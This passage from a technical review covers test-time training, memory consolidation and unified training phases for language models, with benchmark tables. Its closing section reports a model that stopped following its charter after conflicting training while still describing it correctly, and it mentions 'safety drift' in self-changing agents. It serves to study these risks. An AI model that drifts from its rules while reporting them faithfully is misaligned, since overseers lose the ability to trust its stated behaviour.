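This effect is called interference. The two keys have a dot product of 0.6, so 60% of the correction for the second key also changes the result for the first. Perpendicular keys, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), wouldn't interfere. But a space with d dimensions can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so a long text eventually produces more keys than the matrix can store without interference. *Double-Take* (2026) treats storing many associations without interference as one of three requirements for a good memory of this kind.

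### TTT layers

In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) replaced attention with "TTT layers" that work this way. Each layer's fast weights were either a matrix or a small two-layer network, and they learned to produce each token's value from its key.

Ordinary training has to prepare the rest of the model for this. An inner loop updates the fast weights as the model reads a text. An outer loop then adjusts all the other weights, including those that produce the keys and values, to reduce the next-token loss, so the model learns what is worth storing. The researchers trained their models from scratch.

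Updating after every token is slow because each step has to wait for the one before, so the researchers computed gradients for 16 tokens at a time, all from the same weights. If W starts at zero and the program computes every gradient from that point, the method becomes linear attention, an older fixed-size substitute for full attention. In a model with 125 million parameters, switching from a single batch of 2,048 tokens to batches of 16 lowered perplexity (e raised to the power of the next-token loss) from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest improvement from any change they tested.

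In models of about 1.3 billion parameters, predictions kept improving with more context up to 32,000 tokens, the longest length tested. The recurrent network Mamba's predictions stopped improving after 16,000. The two-layer version made the best use of long texts but ran slowly because the chip had to move so much data to and from memory.

### TTT-E2E

Each TTT layer minimized its own loss, which was only indirectly related to predicting text. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) instead used the whole model's next-token loss in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. Their method, TTT-E2E, continues the pre-training task on the text the model is reading. It combines sliding-window attention over 8,000 tokens with a gradient step after each batch of 1,000. The window lets the model attend to tokens in the current batch, which the weights haven't yet learned from.

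The updates change only the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in the last quarter of the network. MLPs are the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. Each of the updated blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect knowledge from pre-training. In a 24-layer model, updating one or three layers provided too little storage for long texts, while updating 12 worked about as well as updating six.

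A conventionally trained model is a poor starting point for test-time training because its training didn't take later updates into account. Tandon and colleagues therefore ran the updates on every training text and adjusted the starting weights to reduce the loss measured during those updates. In a small demonstration using models without attention, test-time updates barely helped a conventionally trained model, but a model trained this way did almost as well as one with full attention.

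The main model had 3 billion parameters. Its next-token loss was lower than with full attention, even at 128,000 tokens, and it processed a text of that length 2.7 times faster. But training was 3.4 times slower at 8,000 tokens, and developers usually do most of their pre-training on texts about this short.

The model already had a lower loss in the first 1,000 tokens, before its first update, so part of its advantage does not come from memory. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its starting weights only have to suit the beginning of a text, because updates will adapt them later, while fixed weights have to suit every position.

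They also tested exact recall by hiding a passkey in a long, unrelated text. The table shows how often each model found it.

| Method | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Sliding window only | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| TTT-E2E | 100% | 46% | 24% | 13% | 6% |

The 8,000-token window covers half of a 16,000-token text and about 6% of a 128,000-token one, which closely matches the scores in the last two rows. TTT-E2E apparently found the passkey only when it was still in the window, so the updated weights didn't help on this test. A random code does little to help predict the text around it, so next-token training tends to discard it. Losing such details is a problem for finding one clause in a contract, though it may not matter for following the plot of a novel.

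### In-Place TTT

TTT layers and TTT-E2E both require a developer to design and train a model for test-time updates from the start. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, adapted existing models instead. They left attention unchanged and used the last matrix of the MLP in selected layers as the fast weights. The numbers that enter this matrix serve as the key. The value is a learned combination of the embeddings of nearby tokens, including later ones. (An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token.)

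Suppose "Captain Ahab" appears early in a text and "Captain" comes up again later. Storing "Ahab" under the key for "Captain" helps the model predict the next word, while storing "Captain" itself there doesn't. Feng and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which the embeddings of different tokens are nearly perpendicular.

Their loss is −⟨Wk, v⟩, which falls as the output lines up with the value. A gradient step adds ηvkᵀ to the matrix without first subtracting what the memory already returns, so the program can compute the updates for many blocks of text in parallel and add them up. But this also causes more interference. In the two-dimensional example, this rule would return (3, 2.2) for the first key and (1.8, 2.6) for the second, and both values would be wrong.

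Preparing a model took about 35 billion tokens of further training on long texts, similar in scale to the context extension that many developers already do. Feng and colleagues gave two copies of Qwen3-4B this training, one with fast weights and one without. On RULER, the long-context test, the copy with fast weights scored 78.7 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 74.3 for the other copy, and 77.0 at 128,000 tokens, compared with 74.8. At 4,000 tokens, it scored slightly lower, at 96.1 compared with 96.6.

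These models kept full attention, so their fast weights did not have to replace it. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained 4-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that fast weights recovered only part of the performance lost with a sliding window. At 8,000 tokens, fast weights raised a sliding-window model's RULER score from 9.9 to 26.8, but a model with full attention and no fast weights scored 38.1.

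### TTT-NTP

TTT-NTP, the method in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026), uses the same matrix as In-Place TTT but stores different values in it. Each value comes from the internal state that the same layer computes at the next token. This state reflects the whole text up to that point, while In-Place TTT uses only the embeddings of a few nearby tokens.

After the model has read the prompt, the program fits a single correction to all the stored pairs together:

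$$\min_{\Delta W}\;\lVert V-(W+\Delta W)K\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2$$

The columns of K and V are the keys and values from at most the last 8,192 tokens of the prompt, and λ penalizes large changes. The program applies the correction, generates the answer and restores the original matrix.

Fitting the pairs together avoids some of the interference that comes from storing them one after another. In the two-dimensional example, with almost no penalty, the fit would find

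$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&-2.25\\1&1.75\end{pmatrix}$$

which returns both values exactly. With thousands of pairs, an exact fit may not exist, but the method still makes a large difference. When the researchers used a simple sum of updates at this stage, Llama's average RULER score collapsed to 12.6.

The method needs 0.1 billion to 2 billion tokens of further training, depending on the model. The table shows average RULER scores over input lengths from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The middle two columns show results with the same amount of further training as TTT-NTP.

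| Model | As released | Further training only | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP | Gain over released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.7 | 3.9 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 70.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 73.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 86.0 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 71.4 | 2.9 |

The further training alone made the three larger models worse, but with TTT-NTP they did better than the original models. The table doesn't include results for the TTT-NTP models with test-time updates switched off, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the updates.

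In-Place TTT scored below all four released models. This seems to contradict the earlier results, but Feng and colleagues used far more training and compared their models with equally trained ones rather than the released versions. Compared with equally trained models, In-Place TTT helped Llama here but not the other three.

The gains also varied with input length. Qwen3-4B gained 11.7 points at 16,000 tokens but lost 3.5 at 4,000. On LongBench-v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about real documents, Llama's score rose from 25.6% to 31.2%, or 12 more correct answers out of 215. The original score was about what guessing would give.

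TTT-NTP doesn't reduce the computation or memory needed for long prompts, because the model still reads them with full attention, keeps the whole cache, and does extra work to fit the correction. RULER tests exact recall, but a model with a complete cache can look up any earlier token. The gains therefore suggest that fast weights help a model use information it can already reach, not that they can store it in place of the cache. TTT-E2E reduces the computation needed to read long texts, but it loses exact details once they leave the window.

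### Select-TTT

In-Place TTT gives every part of a text the same influence on the fast weights, although a question may depend on only a few sentences. *Select-TTT* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested In-Place TTT on LongMemEval-S, which has 500 questions about chat histories of around 115,000 tokens. The method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy only from 33.4% to 33.6%, and lowered Qwen3-4B's from 27.2% to 25.4%.

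The benchmark identifies the sessions that contain each answer, so the researchers could separately change the strength of updates from relevant and irrelevant text. Strengthening the updates from relevant text raised Llama's accuracy from 33.6% to 37.8%, while strengthening those from irrelevant text lowered it from 34.8% to 29.6%.

A real system doesn't know where the answer is. Select-TTT estimates this from how well the model's internal state in each chunk of text predicts the words of the question. It multiplies the update from chunk i by

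$$\lambda_i=\min\!\left(M,\;n\,\frac{e^{-s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{-s_j/\tau}}\right)$$

Here n is the number of chunks, and s is the average negative log-probability of the question's tokens at the most relevant tenth of positions in the chunk. The researchers set τ to 0.1 and the cap M to 10. Three chunks with scores of 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2 get multipliers of about 2.0, 0.73 and 0.27. The multipliers average 1 before the cap applies, so the method mostly redistributes the updates among the chunks.

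Select-TTT updates the same weights and uses the same loss as In-Place TTT, and it can use a model already prepared for that method. It raised accuracy on LongMemEval-S to 37.4% for Llama and 28.8% for Qwen. On LoCoMo, another test of memory for long conversations, both models scored about one point higher than they originally did.

The relevance estimate is rough. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, the top-ranked chunk contained the answer 20% of the time, and at least one of the top five did 58% of the time. The program also needs the question before it updates the weights, so weights updated for one question may not suit the next.

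### Keeping updates after the conversation

Developers normally discard all these changes. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) describes fast weights that return to their learned starting values between texts. In-Place TTT also resets its fast weights when a new document begins, so that information from one document doesn't affect another.

If the changes persisted in a shared model, one user's private document could influence the answers another user gets. Giving each user a separate set of fast weights would avoid this, but errors and the effects of misleading text could still build up. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that developers can undo a bad weight update. But restoring an earlier copy also removes anything useful the model has learned since.

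Consolidation means moving information from temporary memory into more lasting weights. Researchers often compare it to sleep, but they also use that comparison for methods that keep nothing after the current text. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, for example, Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) have a model go over its recent context several times before clearing its cache, updating its fast weights on each pass. The fast weights start from zero for every new text.

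Their experiments do show that a good memory needs computation as well as space. In one task, the model read four rows of 24 zeros and ones and had to predict each row's first digit after a fixed rule had changed the row several times. With a single pass, accuracy dropped quickly as the number of changes rose, though the amount to remember stayed the same. Across their tasks, extra passes helped most on problems that needed the most reasoning. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) cautions that the researchers designed their synthetic data to test reasoning about cleared context, so the benefit for models trained on web text was unclear.

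Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) aim for lasting learning in *Language Models Need Sleep*. Their model has several blocks of weights that update at different rates. Before a faster block changes, the program adds a small set of new weights to a slower one. It keeps the slower block's older weights frozen to protect what they store, and trains the new weights with distillation and reinforcement learning so that the updated model behaves as the old one did. In a second stage called "dreaming," the model writes its own practice examples, and reinforcement learning rewards those that improve its performance.

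They tested consolidation without the dreaming stage on three text classification datasets, with new categories arriving over time. It was more accurate than keeping the examples in the prompt or using elastic weight consolidation, an older method that limits changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on. This is evidence that a model can add knowledge without losing what it learned before, but sorting short texts into categories is a narrow test. The slower blocks also need spare capacity for the weights that each sleep adds.

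*Consolidator* (2026) reports a more controlled test, in which a small model learned a rule from examples and then an updated version of it. The researchers then cleared the model's cache and short-term memory. The model applied the updated rule correctly 87% of the time, compared with about 18% when the program copied the short-term memory across without a learned conversion. The test measured retention of the newest information but not of unrelated older knowledge.

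Results on long conversations are weaker. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) describes CLAM, a system that converts conversations into weight changes without gradient steps. On LongMemEval-S, CLAM was 15.0 to 15.6% accurate using these weight changes alone, compared with 5.2 to 7.5% for a fine-tuned alternative. The full system also keeps a buffer of past episodes, and it beat every weights-only method by at least 28.7 points. Most of its accuracy therefore came from the buffer, which is still the safer place for details that an assistant must remember exactly.

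## Whether the phases need to be separate

Test-time training updates a model while it is in use, so training and use overlap. Researchers have also mixed the earlier phases by putting reasoning data into pre-training and reinforcement learning into mid-training. If these changes help, the usual sequence may be as much a matter of convenience as of technical need.

### Reasoning data in pre-training

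In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pre-trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. One model's data contained only general text, mathematics and code. For the others, a fifth of the tokens were questions with worked answers, which developers usually save for later phases. After the same SFT and GRPO, a model pre-trained with the worked answers averaged 56.7 on eight tests, compared with 37.9 for the model without them. The gap was widest in competition math (45.2 against 12.3 on the 2024 AIME) and small on GPQA-Diamond (31.7 against 28.2).

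The researchers conclude that later training can't make up for weak pre-training, but they tested this only by doubling the ordinary model's SFT data. That raised its average after SFT from 26.6 to 34.0, still below the 37.3 of the weakest model with early reasoning data. However, the other models had seen about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pre-training, and no model received those tokens in mid-training instead. The study therefore shows that this data is valuable, but not that it has to be included in pre-training.

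The best data also differed between phases. In pre-training, a large, varied collection produced a better base model than a small set of carefully chosen long solutions (64.1 against 55.0). In SFT, the small set did better (45.0 against 31.5). So even if both phases should include reasoning data, the same mixture may not suit both.

### Reinforcement learning in mid-training

Reinforcement learning needs an answer to check the model's output against, and the next token provides one at every position in ordinary text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason before predicting a token and rewarded it for a correct prediction.

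*Reinforcement Mid-Training* applies this only to selected tokens and uses the ordinary next-token loss for the rest. It also rewards the model for keeping its reasoning close to a target length, which shrinks from 800 tokens to 160 during training. After the same GRPO training on math problems, a Qwen3-14B model trained this way scored 64.3%, compared with 54.2% for one trained without the extra phase.

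"Mid-training" is a loose description here, because the starting model had already been through post-training and the new phase used only 4,051 training items, drawn from a set of competition problems. Some of the gain may also come from learning to be brief. Answers in the later GRPO phase were limited to 4,096 tokens, so a concise model was less likely to run out of space.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because it started from a base model, Llama 3 8B. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, inserted short passages of reasoning into web pages and mathematical text, and the researchers trained the Llama model on the result. They then had it write its own reasoning and continue a passage, and gpt-oss-120b judged whether the continuation matched the original well enough to earn a reward. The table shows average accuracy on five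 math and science tests after a final round of ordinary RLVR.

| Training before the final RLVR | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Ordinary text | 16.5% |
| Text with added reasoning | 34.8% |
| Text with added reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 38.4% |

Reinforcement learning in mid-training helped, but the added reasoning accounted for most of the improvement. Much of this reasoning came from a model about 15 times the size of the model being trained, so the result is partly distillation.

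### How reinforcement learning becomes likelihood fitting

These methods still treat reinforcement learning and text prediction as different kinds of training. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that one algorithm can cover pre-training, mid-training, SFT and some forms of reinforcement learning. The first three already use the next-token loss. For reinforcement learning, the paper builds on MaxRL, a method from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

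Suppose a program gives each answer y to a problem x a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model's chance of solving the problem is

$$p_\theta(x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise p, while MaxRL tries to raise its logarithm. The gradient of the logarithm is

$$\nabla\ln p_\theta(x)=\frac{1}{p_\theta(x)}\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y \underbrace{\frac{r(x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(x)}}_{\pi_\theta^{+}(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

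The second step uses the identity ∇π = π∇ln π. The marked fraction, π⁺, is the probability of answer y among the model's correct answers. The whole expression is therefore the gradient of the log-likelihood, averaged over those correct answers. A MaxRL step does the same thing as an SFT step on correct answers the model has just written.

For example, suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.15 and another with probability 0.05, and everything else it writes is wrong. Then p is 0.2, and π⁺ gives the two correct answers probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, each five times its original value. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) uses this common factor to show that the KL divergence from π⁺ to the model is −ln p, the quantity MaxRL reduces. In this example it is 1.61.

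Unlike the rejection-sampled SFT that DeepSeek used for R1, MaxRL keeps drawing new answers as the model changes.

MaxRL also gives hard problems more weight. The ordinary gradient, ∇p, equals p∇ln p, so a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gets a fiftieth of the weight of one it solves half the time. With MaxRL, both get the same weight. *RL2ML* (2026) sets out the connection with pass@k:

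$$\nabla\ln p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes only pass@1, the first term of this sum. MaxRL also optimizes the chance of success within many attempts. Yue and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR can reduce that chance.

The program can only estimate p from a limited number of attempts. If two of 16 are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of 16/2 = 8 and each wrong one gets zero. If none is correct, the model learns nothing from the problem. With N attempts, a problem's average weight is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, 16 attempts give an average weight of about 0.15, which is well above the 0.01 of ordinary reinforcement learning but still far below 1.

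### One mixture for all the phases

Once every phase uses the same loss, they can share a single training set whose composition changes over time. At step t, Song and colleagues draw examples from the mixture

$$q_t(x,y)=\sum_s \lambda_{s,t}\,\rho_{s,t}(x)\,\mu_{s,t}(y\mid x),\qquad \lambda_{s,t}\ge 0,\quad \sum_s\lambda_{s,t}=1$$

and minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta;q_t)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q_t}\big[\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

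Here s is a source of data, λ is its share of the mixture, ρ is its distribution of prompts, and μ is its distribution of answers or text. Pre-training and mid-training text has an empty prompt. For SFT, μ is the distribution of example answers, and for reinforcement learning it is π⁺.

Training in stages is a special case of unified training, which lets the data sources overlap. In staged training, the share λ is first 1 for pre-training text and 0 for everything else, then 1 for mid-training text alone, and so on.

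The argument doesn't cover all current post-training. The clipping and KL penalties used in PPO and GRPO can break the exact match with likelihood fitting. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends MaxRL to graded rewards, but the researchers' scheme has no source for the rejected answers that DPO uses. Phases that share a loss can still differ in their effects, since PRISM found that mid-training moved a model's weights hundreds of times further than reinforcement learning did.

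### Logic puzzles from scratch

Song and colleagues first tested unified training on a 124-million-parameter model, using 20 billion tokens of pre-training text and 510 million tokens of solved logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model had to work out who lives on which floor of a building from clues such as "Zoe lives 3 floors above Ella." The solved puzzles used certain kinds of clue, and reinforcement learning introduced new combinations of them, such as "the best friend of the person on the highest floor."

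The staged models finished pre-training, then trained on only the solved puzzles, and then went through reinforcement learning. For the unified models, the solved puzzles made up 3% to 33% of the tokens in roughly the last fifth of pre-training. Most unified runs also included some solved puzzles during reinforcement learning.

The best unified models beat the best staged model on all three tests. The staged model solved 24.5% of puzzles with eight or nine people, 16.9% with 10 or 11, and 5.6% with 12, a size that never appeared in training. The researchers show the unified results only in graphs. They also picked the best of about 30 unified setups but only six staged ones, which favors the unified method.

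When the researchers compared models by total compute, staged training gave the highest accuracy at intermediate budgets on the two tests with familiar puzzle sizes. Unified training led at the smallest and largest budgets on those tests, and at nearly all budgets on the 12-person puzzles. The pass@16 results are harder to interpret, because staged training was more efficient according to the main text, but unified training did better at small and large budgets according to the appendix.

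The difference in forgetting was much larger. The table shows results before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Loss on pre-training text | Average of five general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 2.537 | 42.4 |
| Unified, all five mixtures | 2.537 to 2.540 | 41.9 to 42.4 |
| Staged, least forgetting | 4.135 | 38.5 |
| Staged, best after reinforcement learning | 12.356 | 35.1 |

The staged models had no replay, which made their mid-training harsher than the version most developers use. The unified models trained on a mixture of general text and puzzles while the learning rate fell, which is close to what many developers already call mid-training. The experiment therefore supports replay at least as much as it supports removing the boundary between the two phases.

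Continuing to mix in general pre-training text during reinforcement learning is a bigger change. This also reduced forgetting, but it lowered puzzle scores in most comparisons.

### Mixed data during math training

The second test used a 0.76-billion-parameter model that had already been pre-trained on 355 billion tokens and then mid-trained on 18 billion. Song and colleagues then trained it on math problems with reinforcement learning. In the unified runs, they mixed in examples from another 240 million tokens of web text, mathematics, code and worked reasoning. They trained the staged model on this data before reinforcement learning.

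In the table, the math and coding columns each average two tests. SciQ and MMLU are multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. The last column shows the change in loss on held-out mid-training text, and a negative number means an improvement.

| Training | Math | Coding | SciQ | MMLU | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.2 | 16.5 | 51.0 | 37.0 | 0 |
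| Staged | 24.2 | 20.6 | 53.0 | 37.5 | +0.047 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 24.8 | 20.3 | 50.2 | 37.1 | +0.074 |
| 0.5% mixed data | 24.3 | 16.5 | 62.0 | 40.0 | −0.087 |
| 2% mixed data | 24.0 | 15.4 | 67.0 | 40.7 | −0.127 |
| 2% at first, falling to zero halfway | 24.8 | 18.9 | 64.3 | 40.1 | −0.063 |

Mixing made little difference to math accuracy, but it improved general knowledge and lowered the loss. The SciQ gains may partly reflect the answer format, because the scoring required the answer letter to appear in a specific place. The MMLU gain of about three points is better evidence of improved knowledge, since that test compares the probabilities of the answer choices and doesn't depend on what the model writes.

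Math training alone raised coding accuracy by almost four points, but including a constant 0.5% of mixed data removed the whole gain. Ending the mixture halfway through recovered part of it. Surprisingly, so did removing the main code sources from the mixture, which raised coding accuracy from 16.5 to 18.7. The researchers don't explain why.

This drawback disappeared with further training. After the same reinforcement learning on coding tasks, all four unified models were more accurate than the staged model. The unified model with 5% mixed data in its earlier math phase scored 32.7% on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, compared with 29.8% for the staged model.

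A KL penalty didn't work as well as mixing. A strong penalty reduced forgetting but also hurt math performance, much as OpenAI had found with InstructGPT.

The researchers acknowledge that their experiments are small and that most used one type of reinforcement learning task at a time. They found no mixture or schedule that was best for everything, and they didn't study how the learning rate should change with the data. They also accept that adapting a finished model to a new task will still need a separate stage.

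### Why developers still use stages

Reinforcement learning can't usefully start until the model succeeds occasionally. After pre-training alone, the 124-million-parameter model solved none of the test puzzles, even with 64 attempts at each, so it had no correct answers to learn from. Even the unified runs, which overlapped the data sources, began reinforcement learning only after pre-training had ended.

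Stages also let developers reuse an expensive base model, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o. Other companies start from open models that they couldn't afford to pre-train. If every product needed its own mixture from early in pre-training, each would need a new run. Finding the best mixture for the whole process is also expensive, because testing each one takes a new run. Song and colleagues didn't test unified pre-training on their larger model because of the computing cost.

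The phases also need different equipment. Pre-training only reads stored text, while reinforcement learning also needs sandboxes and a supply of fresh attempts. The unified system shows that one trainer can take data from both. But if a large laboratory combined the phases at its usual scale, a sandbox failure could interrupt pre-training, which doesn't need sandboxes when run separately.

Scarce data is a weaker reason for a firm boundary between phases, because developers can save their best text for later by gradually changing the mixture. Zhang and colleagues found that the best split between mid-training and reinforcement learning depends on how difficult the problems are, which also favours adjusting the share of each over following a fixed sequence.

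Separate stages also make mistakes easier to find. If a model gets worse at coding after mid-training, its developers can return to the previous checkpoint, change one source and try again. If several sources changed together, they would need many more comparison runs to find the cause. However, a checkpoint's score can be a poor guide to the final result. Among the staged puzzle models, the one that did best after reinforcement learning had outscored every unified model before that phase, but it finished behind the best unified model.

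For now, the evidence favours softening the boundaries between phases rather than removing them. Models clearly benefit when each phase includes some data from earlier phases, but they gain nothing from starting reinforcement learning before they can solve any problems.

### How the law counts later training

Some AI laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. If they counted only pre-training compute, a developer could stay below the threshold by moving training into later phases.

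The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities," which bring extra safety obligations, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, that total includes all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later training and generating synthetic data. The guidelines treat further development by the same company as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model generally becomes a provider with its own obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training computing.

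California's SB 53, also from 2025, sets its limit at 10²⁶ operations. It counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. A model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training and 4 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning would therefore exceed the limit, although neither phase would alone.

Merging or renaming the phases makes little difference to a developer's total under either set of rules. The European rules depend more on who does the training. It is less clear how either law would treat small weight changes that a model makes while working on one user's input.

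OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested a limit based on pre-training loss, which would depend more on the boundary between pre-training and later phases. If a developer mixed reinforcement learning into pre-training, there might be no separate base model to measure.

### Testing a model whose weights change

Developers normally test a fixed set of weights before release. With test-time training, that test covers only the starting weights, and nobody can test every version that users' inputs might produce.

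Chen and colleagues survey 1,250 papers on self-improving AI and describe training and use as merging into "a continuum of update timescales." They cite work that found declining abilities and "safety drift" in agents that change over time, even without an attacker. But they cite it when discussing agents that build up reusable skills, and such agents can change while the model's weights stay the same.

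The best evidence on changing weights is indirect. Hübotter and colleagues' classifiers did much worse on other pictures after specializing in one. Baines and colleagues' model mostly stopped following its charter after a little conflicting training, though it still described the charter correctly. These experiments show that a model can change in ways that an earlier test, or a simple question about its rules, would miss. Neither experiment measured whether ordinary test-time training on a user's document makes a language model less safe, and no published work seems to have tested this directly.

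Such a test would not be hard to design. Researchers could let a model adapt to ordinary documents, misleading ones and ones written to weaken its safeguards, then run the same safety tests on the original and adapted weights. If a system keeps its changes, researchers would have to repeat the tests after many updates, because individually harmless changes could add up to a harmful one. Restoring the original weights after each input would prevent this accumulation, but the model would still answer each input with untested weights.
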